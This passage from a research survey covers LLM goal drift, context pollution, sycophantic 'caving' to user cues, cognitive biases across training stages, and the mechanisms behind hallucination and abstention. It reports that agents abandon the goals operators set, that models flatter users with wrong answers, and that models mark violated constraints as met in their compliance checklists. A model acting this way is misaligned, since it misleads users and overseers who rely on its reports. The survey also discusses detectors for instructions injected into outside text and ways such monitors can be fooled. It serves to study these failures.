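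Suppose the instruction makes a short reply 20 times as likely as a long one, and each long reply in the transcript doubles the odds of another. The chance of a long reply starts at 1 in 21, or about 5%. It rises to 44% after four long replies and 62% after five. Like the "jelly" and "honey" example, this calculation is simplified. Each short reply also makes another short one more likely, so a model's copying of its own past behaviour can also keep it on its task.

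In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. Models made more mistakes when the transcript already contained their earlier ones, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were still prone to it, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

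### Replies that spoil later replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need to see their own earlier replies. They had four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, write the next reply in real conversations from two public collections, with different amounts of history. GPT-5 compared each result with a reply based on the full transcript.

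Replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full transcript. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked about as well as keeping everything, partly because 36.4% of users' later messages made sense on their own. Removing all the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot.

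Huang and colleagues then looked for cases of what they call context pollution, in which an earlier reply made a later one worse. In one conversation, a user received code for UMAP, a data-analysis method, and then asked for a different one, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug.

Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found pollution in 104 of them (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common type, with 39 cases, GPT-5.2 drifted from the task by keeping to the content or structure of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. In 27 other cases, it repeated a false statement that it had hallucinated in an earlier reply.

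To test whether the length of the history caused the pollution, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length in the 96 cases from the three largest categories. The pollution disappeared in all 96. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can't carry over a mistake from a reply that is no longer there. The researchers also don't report in how many of the 96 cases the pollution would have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

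*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) found that models do much worse when a user reveals a problem piece by piece than when the whole problem comes in one message. Huang and colleagues repeated this test on school mathematics problems with the model's earlier replies removed, and the models recovered part of the lost accuracy. Some of the original errors came from details that a model had invented before it had all the facts and then treated as given.

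### Trading agents and their goals

An agent that works alone for a long time has more opportunity to build up such patterns. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. A competing goal, such as maximising profit, required buying different stocks, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

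In some runs, the agent received messages that favoured the competing goal, including news of more successful rivals, complaints from employees and investors, and distracting technical questions. Once the agent started to give way, it also received good news about its strategy. No message directly told it to change its goal. In other runs, the system prompt told the agent to pursue the competing goal until it met a condition, such as managing more than $5 billion, and then return to its main goal. A third group of runs combined the messages with the temporary instruction.

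The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no switch. Let $\phi$ be the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks suited to its main goal. Let $\psi$ be the share of its final portfolio in stocks suited to the temporary goal. With $e$ for the evaluated run and $b$ for the baseline, the two drift scores are

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

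If an agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its action score is 0.2. The inaction score applies only after a switch, when the agent should sell the stocks it bought for the temporary goal.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted under pressure. Their action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, with an instruction to ignore everything except the agent's "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift in every model.

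Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least. With the stronger prompt, it kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Its action score, where higher means more drift, was zero in all 240 runs with a switch, and its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 trading quarters on the temporary goal. Claude's result depended on the prompt, though. With the weaker prompt and profit as the goal, it was one of two models that scored above 0.9.

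Switching goals caused more drift than pressure alone. An agent under pressure can stay on task by repeating what it did before, but after a switch it has to break with its own record. Arike and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the part of the transcript that covered the temporary goal:

- They replaced it with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in every model, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell stocks. Distance from the original instruction therefore explains little of the drift.
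- They kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose as the number of these replies grew.

An agent that copied random strings would buy nothing and get the maximum drift score, so the high scores in the second test may reflect inaction more than pursuit of the wrong goal. Models that drifted more in this test also tended to drift more in the original runs, but most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call this evidence for pattern-matching only suggestive.

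### Drift inherited from another model

Newer agents drift much less under the same pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted noticeably over 30 quarters.

The newer models then received the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and took over for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, generally moved further from the goal. Reasoning models resisted drift better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the goal.

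This is stronger evidence for pattern-matching than the random strings, because the same models under the same kind of pressure behaved differently when the transcript changed. However, the score measures the current portfolio, so a new model that inherits the wrong stocks starts with a high score and has to sell them to lower it. In a harder version with a goal switch, most models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. All the handover runs under pressure started from one transcript, so they show that a model can inherit drift but don't measure how often it does.

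Agents can also break down without anyone pushing them towards another goal. *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, has runs of more than 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, every model in that test had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses showed no clear connection with how full the model's context window was. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.)

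### Keeping to a research brief

A user who asks for improvements can also unintentionally push a model away from the original conditions. Kruthof (2026) tested this in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, using 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources or a minimum sample size. Seven models wrote a proposal and revised it over six turns. In the pressure condition, the user made requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component."

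After each of the first five turns, a separate copy of the conversation asked the model to restate the brief. The main conversation never included the answer. Kruthof's main measure, the knows-but-violates (KBV) rate, combines the last of these restatements with a judge's score for the final proposal:

$$\text{KBV} = \frac{\text{pressure runs with restatement accuracy}\geq 80\%\text{ and adherence}<4}{\text{all pressure runs}}$$

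Adherence is scored from 0 to 4, and any score below 4 means the proposal stretched or violated at least one constraint. The table gives KBV as judged by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It also gives the difference in average adherence between single-turn proposals and those written under pressure.

| Model | Change in adherence (Opus) | KBV (Opus) | KBV (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.01 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
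| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.05 | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.17 | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.30 | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.64 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.37 | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.70 | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Every restatement that wasn't cut short passed the 80% threshold, so in practice KBV is the share of proposals with less than full marks for adherence. The brief was still in the transcript, so the model only had to copy it. The restatements therefore show that the constraints were available to the model, but not that it took them into account when writing the proposal.

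KBV also counts proposals that broke the brief from the start, so it doesn't measure drift by itself. When the Opus judge scored each turn of Flash-Lite's pressure runs, 42.1% of proposals already fell short at turn 1. The share rose to 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% at turn 5. The change in adherence is a better measure of drift, and for GPT-5.4 it was almost zero.

In another condition, the models had to restate the brief after turns 2 and 4 as part of the main conversation. This reminder didn't prevent most of the failures, which suggests that forgetting wasn't their main cause. KBV fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama and from 76.3% to 72.4% for Flash-Lite. It didn't change for Gemini Pro. For Sonnet, which GPT-5.4 judged in this comparison, it fell from 98.7% to 86.8%. That result is less certain because a limit on output length cut off many of Sonnet's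 replies.

The models' own reports of compliance did not help identify violations. The prompt asked for a checklist of constraints with the final proposal. Checklists from the five commercial models included 229 constraints that the judge had found stretched or violated. The models marked none of these as unmet and 223 as met. If the judge was right, those 223 entries are hallucinations about a text in the same conversation.

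A model that adds a component may also just be following the latest request. Kruthof accepts that this could explain part of the effect but doubts it explains all of it, because models responded very differently to identical requests.

### When judges disagree

On the same runs, GPT-5.4 scored adherence an average of 0.535 points lower than Opus. This gap is larger than the effect of pressure, which lowered average adherence by 0.32 points according to Opus and 0.34 according to GPT-5.4. The gap has a large effect on KBV because 84.5% of the scores under pressure were 3 or 4, just either side of the cut-off. The judges agreed much more closely on how far pressure lowered each model's score, where their estimates differed by at most 0.18 points. The evidence that pressure reduces adherence is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one KBV rate.

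The severity and number of violations depend on the judge. Of the proposals that counted towards KBV, Opus gave 91.1% a score of 3, which means a constraint was stretched rather than violated outright. Four volunteers, including Kruthof, rated a sample of proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. In 486 checks of individual constraints, the volunteers found 27 violations where the AI judge found none. Including stretched constraints, the volunteers found 61 problems and the judge found 26.

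The effect of pressure also looks larger in the human ratings. Raters found at least one violation in 7.7% of the single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The sample is small, but it suggests that the AI judges' scores understate the drift.

Some measures track the whole conversation instead of grading the final answer. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes an Intent Drift Score that combines changes in meaning, structure and timing over a dialogue. The score reportedly has a correlation of more than 0.82 with human ratings. Even a score that correlates well across dialogues can miss a single broken constraint, which may be all that matters to the user.

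### Drift and failure to update

A model can lose the task by drifting from a fixed request or by continuing with the old request after the user changes it. Menon and colleagues observed the second failure when they replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters of trading. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched to the new one.

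Tack, Laban and Neville at Microsoft studied such changes systematically in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026). They took test questions with known answers and worked backwards from each one to create a conversation that ends with the original question. During the conversation, the user can reveal a detail ("I am vegan"), revise one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch tasks (from finding a restaurant to booking a table).

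GPT-5.5 answered 99.0% of the mathematics questions correctly when each came in a single message. This fell to 96.0% after two reveals, 97.0% after two revisions, 87.5% after two switches and 80.5% after two of each. Some results on other tasks had a different cause. For example, GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero on software problems, largely because it used up its permitted tool calls.

Two further tests separate identifying the current request from carrying it out. In one, GPT-5.1 had to state what the user currently wanted after each turn. It was right 98% of the time with two reveals, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two switches. In the other, GPT-5.5 wrote database queries, and each message restated the current request in full. After task switches, this raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request came in a single message. Most of the loss therefore came from failing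 to identify the current request. The remaining five-point gap could come from the outdated text still in the conversation, but that is only five questions out of 100.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated drift from failure to update more directly by having users accept or reject the same change. In one example, a user is buying four bags and suggests buying two instead. If the user then rejects the idea, a model that calculates the price of two bags has drifted from the original task. If the user accepts it, a model that still calculates the price of four has failed to update. The table shows average accuracy for eight models on 414 tasks.

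| What happens to the request | Everything in one message | Spread over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| User adds two clarifying questions | not tested | 51.0% |
| User proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| User proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Over several turns, proposing a change and then rejecting it lowered accuracy by 8 points, even though the task stayed the same. Harmless clarifying questions also lowered accuracy, by about half as much. Many of the new errors contained the rejected or outdated details, which suggests that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as if it still applies. Rejected changes also caused errors within a single message, so this confusion doesn't require a long exchange.

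The largest loss, 36 points, came from spreading an unchanged task over several turns. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes part of this kind of loss to the simulated users in Laban and colleagues' test, who don't correct a model's false assumptions. Chen and colleagues adapted their tasks from that test, so their figure may also overstate the loss for users who notice and correct a wrong assumption.

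### Reading drift from a model's activations

All these tests detect drift in what a model writes or does. For the narrower kind of drift caused by instructions in outside text, Abdelnabi and colleagues look at a model's internal activations instead. They record the activations at the last token twice, once after the model has read only the user's request ($x_{\text{user}}$) and again after it has also read the outside document ($x_{\text{full}}$). They then subtract one from the other:

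$$\Delta = \text{Act}(x_{\text{full}}) - \text{Act}(x_{\text{user}})$$

A linear classifier learns to distinguish the differences caused by ordinary documents from those caused by documents with an added instruction. Each user's request is the baseline for the difference, so the detector doesn't need a list of permitted tasks.

The standard score for such a detector is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random document with an added instruction above a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The classifier scored at least 0.99 on six models, using test documents that differed from the training documents. On a harder private collection, it scored 0.934 before retraining and 0.989 after.

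Even a very good detector can raise mostly false alarms if its target is rare. Suppose one document in a thousand contains an added instruction, and the detector catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of clean documents. Only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

A related version of the detector, which measures the distance between the two internal states, gave similar readings whether or not the model carried out the added instruction. The detector therefore shows that the model has registered an instruction, but not whether it has drifted from the user's task. Abdelnabi and colleagues also don't know what the activations represent. The difference in activations could reflect the meaning of the new task or just a change in the structure of the text.

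Later work on agents has taken up both problems. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a detector for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The detector's nearly perfect score could come from a shortcut, such as a visual feature that happens to accompany the added text, so the paper recommends control images that separate the feature from the text. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a newer method, BASIS, which tries to distinguish inputs that would divert a model from those it would resist. *DriftNet* itself uses only the log of an agent's actions, so it also works for commercial models whose activations are private.

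Activations can drift without an explicit instruction. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B biased stored memories and recorded its activations just before it chose a setting for a software tool. The memories shifted the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction would. Abdelnabi and colleagues' detector might miss such cases because it was trained only on documents with added instructions. Gradual drift is even harder to detect by comparing activations before and after the model reads outside text, since there may be no single piece of text that marks the change.

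### Pre-training, long contexts and post-training

None of the experiments on trading, research briefs or changing requests compared a base model with the assistant built from it, so the evidence that pre-training is the cause is indirect. The best evidence is the inherited trading transcripts. Next-token prediction rewards continuing a pattern in the text, so pre-training should strengthen any internal circuit that does this. But post-training could teach the same habit, since in most example dialogues the assistant's earlier replies predict its next one well.

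A general weakness with long texts is a poor explanation for some of the results. Kruthof's longest conversations filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, and a rejected change caused errors within one message. But such a weakness may explain the results on software tasks in Tack and colleagues' study, where long records of tool use accumulated. It could also explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell its old stocks when a repeated token replaced the earlier trades.

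Post-training could explain other results at least as well as pre-training. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which are common aims of post-training. Chen and colleagues reduced errors by further training models to answer a long dialogue as an unchanged copy of the same model would answer the same request in one message. Average accuracy rose by 10.8 points across four models. This shows that later training can reduce the problem, but it does not show which stage of training caused it.

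The character a chatbot presents can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how closely three open models' activations matched those typical of a helpful assistant. All three moved away from that character in conversations about therapy or the philosophy of AI, while Llama 3.3 70B stayed much closer to it in writing tasks. The drift therefore depended on the subject as well as the number of turns. One possible reason, discussed in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), is that post-training only partly defines the assistant's character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from both pre-training and post-training.

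## Which biases come from pre-training, and what later training does to them

Most of the failures described so far appeared in finished assistants, whose behaviour reflects both pre-training and post-training. Researchers can separate the two by changing one stage while keeping the other fixed, or by comparing versions of the same model from different points in its training. Both approaches require access to base models and intermediate versions, so nearly all of this work uses fairly small open models.

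### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) applies the first approach to cognitive biases, which are patterns of irrational judgement like those psychologists find in people. A model shows the framing effect, for example, if it prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, so it closely resembles attestation bias.

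The researchers measured each bias with pairs of prompts. In the anchoring test, both prompts ask the model to choose an allocation level, but one first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the expected bias, zero means no bias, and a negative score means a shift in the opposite direction.

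They chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, partly because fine-tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions:

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect (overvaluing a sure outcome) | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

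OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants. T5's developers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Either the base models or the data sets could explain the different scores.

Cross-tuning distinguishes between these explanations by fine-tuning both base models, OLMo and T5, on each data set separately. If the biases come from the fine-tuning data, the two models should become alike after fine-tuning on the same data. If the biases come from pre-training, each model should keep its own pattern whichever data set is used.

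Fine-tuning results also depend partly on chance, such as the order of the examples. Itzhak and colleagues therefore ran each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds. Some biases were near zero in one run and much larger in another. Averaging the three runs gave steadier results. These averages correlated moderately with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

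The researchers treated each fine-tuned model's 32 bias scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. They grouped the points by base model, by fine-tuning data and at random, and compared the distances. The last column of the table gives the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping groups.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
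|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Models from different base models were about 12% further apart than models from the same one, while different fine-tuning data made a difference of only 4%. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without knowing their history reproduced the split by base model with two exceptions. But the groups overlap a great deal, and in a comparison of scores for individual scenarios, fine-tuning data also had a statistically significant, though smaller, effect.

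OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pre-training text, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the text. It also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and may leave more of the base model intact than full fine-tuning would. A second comparison makes both problems less serious. It used versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which have similar architectures, that other developers had fully fine-tuned on the same two data sets. These models also grouped by base model.

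The base models showed almost none of the three biases in the first table, which is harder to explain. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pre-training leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. But fine-tuning might equally create the bias, with the base model determining its direction. A base model may also score near zero just because it can't handle the question format.

### A few attention heads behind several biases

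Sycophancy is a good test of these explanations, because people often blame it on post-training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied a simple form of it. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, but switches to a wrong option when the user adds "I think the answer is B." Gupta and colleagues call the added text a cue and the switch "caving". They used four main types of cue:

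- a suggested answer from the user
- a fake earlier answer, which the prompt attributes to the model
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- an earlier example in the prompt that gives the same question with a wrong answer

Finished assistants caved to all four, at rates from 4% to 98% depending on the model and the cue.

The researchers examined attention heads to find out how a cue reaches the answer. A transformer has many of these heads, each drawing on different earlier positions in the text, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024.

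Activation patching tests whether a particular head matters:

1. Run the model on the question without the cue and record the head's output at the last token, where the answer begins.
2. Run the model on the question with the cue, so that it gives the wrong answer.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the head's output at the last token with the recorded one.

If the answer returns to the correct option, the head helped carry the cue's effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because a probe may detect information the model never uses.

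Gupta and colleagues ranked the heads by how many wrong answers were reversed by patching each one alone, then patched the top eight together on other questions. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching these eight heads reversed between 69% and 92% of the switches, pooled over the four types of cue. Patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

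The four biases seem to share a mechanism, rather than each type of cue having a couple of heads of its own. To test this, the researchers left out one type of cue when they selected the heads, then tested the heads on that type. The heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches in the two models tested.

This evidence comes mainly from English multiple-choice questions, with two further cue types to test generalisation. When the models answered in their own words, patching the shared heads reversed 15.6% of the switches in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama, and in Llama some random sets of heads did nearly as well. The shared heads therefore explain little of the sycophancy in ordinary conversation, at least in these two models.

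### What post-training does to the cue-following heads

If post-training had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their original weights should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues copied some of the base model's weights for the heads into the finished assistant. In the fine-tuned version of Tulu-3-8B, the caving rate was 80% before the copy and 81% to 82% after it. They copied only the weights that determine what a head looks for and how it writes its output, and the heads still received input from the assistant's other layers. The result shows that the change in behaviour doesn't lie in those weights, but other parts of the assistant may have changed.

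Base models and assistants are hard to compare directly because four of the six base models in the study could barely answer questions in chat format. These models had few correct answers to abandon, so they rarely caved, and post-training appeared to increase caving in four of the six pairs. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four pairs, and post-training significantly lowered caving in four of the six pairs. It raised caving in OLMo-2 from 33% to 43%, but that increase wasn't significant when the researchers scored written answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

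A small amount of training was enough for the behaviour to carry over to chat format. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, the Llama base model gave the suggested wrong answer on 86% to 94% of test prompts. A version trained on 939,000 examples did so on 80%. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code produced rates of 81% to 91%.

The lightly trained models also answered only about half of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 73% for the fully fine-tuned version, so some of their wrong answers may reflect a lack of knowledge. But patching the eight heads found in Meta's own Llama assistant reversed 54% to 73% of the switches in the models trained on assistant examples. This suggests that training on a few conversations lets the model use existing heads in a new format.

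Text in the prompt had a similar effect without any training. Eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%. On questions the model could answer in both conditions, it caved in 46% of cases when the dialogue had chat roles and in none when the same text had no roles. That comparison covered only 41 items, and the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

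The last stage of post-training increased the effect of the cues. Gupta and colleagues compared five models before and after a final round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check. The amount by which a cue raised the probability of the wrong option grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. The exception came from a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights changed only 1/45 as much in this round as those of its 8-billion-parameter counterpart, so that comparison was a weak test.

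The increases were often small. In Tulu-3-8B, the cue's effect grew by about 5 percentage points on the published questions, or 4 points with a more complete way of reading the answers. The 13 comparisons also come from only two series of models, so they are not independent.

To find where the change occurred, the researchers ran the earlier version of a model with the later version's attention patterns in six middle layers, and vice versa. If $\Delta$ is the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the wrong option, the share of the difference that the swap accounts for is

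$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{after swap}} - \Delta_{\text{own}}}{\Delta_{\text{other version}} - \Delta_{\text{own}}}$$

Suppose the cue adds 20 points in the earlier version and 25 in the later one. If the swap raises the earlier version's figure to 23, $M$ is 0.6. For cues with a suggested answer, the measured values of $M$ were between 0.61 and 0.73 in both series.

Tulu failed one of the tests the researchers had set in advance, which required the six middle layers to have more than twice the effect of any random set of layers. Some of the random sets included a layer with an important cue-following head, and these had about as much effect as the middle layers. The researchers then ran new random sets without that layer, and none of them accounted for as much as 30% of the difference. The layer is a reasonable explanation for the failure, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the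 first results.

### Familiar names and the default to decline

Post-training has a different effect on questions about obscure people. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the bare sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asks in chat format which sport Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a definitive record of such a person. "Pickleball" is the kind of guess that a calibrated base model has to make about a fact it never saw, and something prevents that guess in chat format.

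Part of the explanation is that base models represent whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 base models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that splits a model's activations into many features, to look for features that were active for one group and not the other.

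The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a feature's direction $d$ to the model's activations $x$:

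$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature only slightly reduced how often the model declined, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown.

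The steering was strong, at about twice the normal size of the activations, and its effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest model, however, post-training seems to have connected a new behaviour, declining such questions, to a signal left by pre-training. The result is good evidence for this because the features came from the base model, while developers teach models to decline in post-training.

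The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Some attention heads normally extract facts from a name, and they attend less to the name when this feature is active.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces how the decision works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses a map of the model's features that estimates how strongly each one activates or suppresses the others. According to this analysis, the model declines by default:

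1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the tendency to decline.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the first two groups, and the model answers.

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. It sometimes answered with a word such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball" when they suppressed the same features on a question about Michael Jordan.

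The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the effects appeared only when the researchers changed the features far more than an ordinary prompt would.

The same mechanism can produce a hallucination. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, who is less well known. For Karpathy, some of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active even though the model didn't know the answer. Strongly suppressing these features made it decline. Apparently, a familiar name can switch off the model's default of declining even when it doesn't know the requested fact, and the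 model then produces a plausible answer from its associations.

### When recognition and knowledge come apart

This is one example in one model, but later work also supports separating recognition from knowledge. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compared models of several sizes and found that even small ones can recognise names, while knowledge of facts depends much more on size. Its familiarity measure detected people the model did not recognise, rather than facts it lacked, and gave similar readings for obscure real athletes and invented ones. A model can therefore recognise many people about whom it has little knowledge.

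Only the largest model in that study, with 11 billion parameters, ever declined to answer, and it did so only a few times in a thousand. A signal of unfamiliarity doesn't prevent hallucination unless some mechanism in the model uses it.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) separated Gemma-4-12B's internal signal of whether a name is familiar from its decision to answer. Steering towards "unfamiliar" made the model decline every question about well-known athletes, and steering towards "familiar" made it answer every question about unknown or invented ones. Intervening on a second direction, in later layers, stopped the model from declining but left the familiarity signal unchanged, so the model can answer even when that signal indicates an unfamiliar name.

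How often a model hallucinates also depends on the type of question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models with questions about invented subjects, covering 15 relations, so every definite answer was a hallucination. Models invented answers more often when the relation was close to linear, meaning that a single formula of multiplication and addition can turn the model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. Such a formula gives a result for any input, including a person who doesn't exist. Other relations may depend more on stored details about each subject, which would make it easier for the model to detect that those details are missing.

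Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at a wider range of unanswerable questions. Some had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. For ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers compared the most likely token that begins an answer with the most likely token that begins an admission of ignorance. The model computes a score for each token, and the difference between the two scores equals the log-odds:

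$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}} = \ln\frac{p(\text{answer token})}{p(\text{decline token})}$$

A positive value means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a value of 3.25, or odds of about 26 to 1 for answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. But they usually leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable questions. Averaged across models, a random answerable question had a higher $\Delta$ than a random unanswerable one 81% of the time.

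Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or decline to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in earlier layers made answering increasingly likely, and those in later layers often had too weak an opposing effect to reverse this. A small classifier that used the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, so the models contained useful information that they didn't use.

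This doesn't fully match the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model declines by default unless it recognizes the name. The ten open models seem to favor answering at first and correct this later. The difference could come from the models, their post-training or the questions, since a question with no definite answer needn't mention an unfamiliar name. Nguyen and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so they can't show which stage of training produced the early preference for answering.

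### The case for post-training as a cause

Post-training may create some of these biases. In earlier work from 2024, Itzhak and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often had stronger cognitive biases than their base models, including some that the base models didn't show. Gupta and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism. People who rate replies may prefer the ones that agree with them. A reward model trained to predict those ratings can learn this preference, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen it.

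Developers' post-training choices affect how much a cue sways a model. A cue raised the probability of the wrong option by 15 to 16 points less in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B assistant than in Tulu-3-8B. Both come from the same base model, so pre-training can't explain the difference.

Tests in conversation also suggest that later training affects bias. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave eight instruction-tuned models decision problems, some with an extra message from the user before the decision. The extra message increased the measured biases in seven models, even when it was neutral. Their scores rose by 0.019 to 0.086, from between 0.34 and 0.44. The eighth model's score, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, fell by 0.101. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that dialogue activates habits from instruction tuning, and that Anthropic's training method suppressed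 bias in Claude.

Both explanations are plausible, but the study included no base models. Its score also counts a shift in either direction as bias, so answers that merely became less stable would raise the score.

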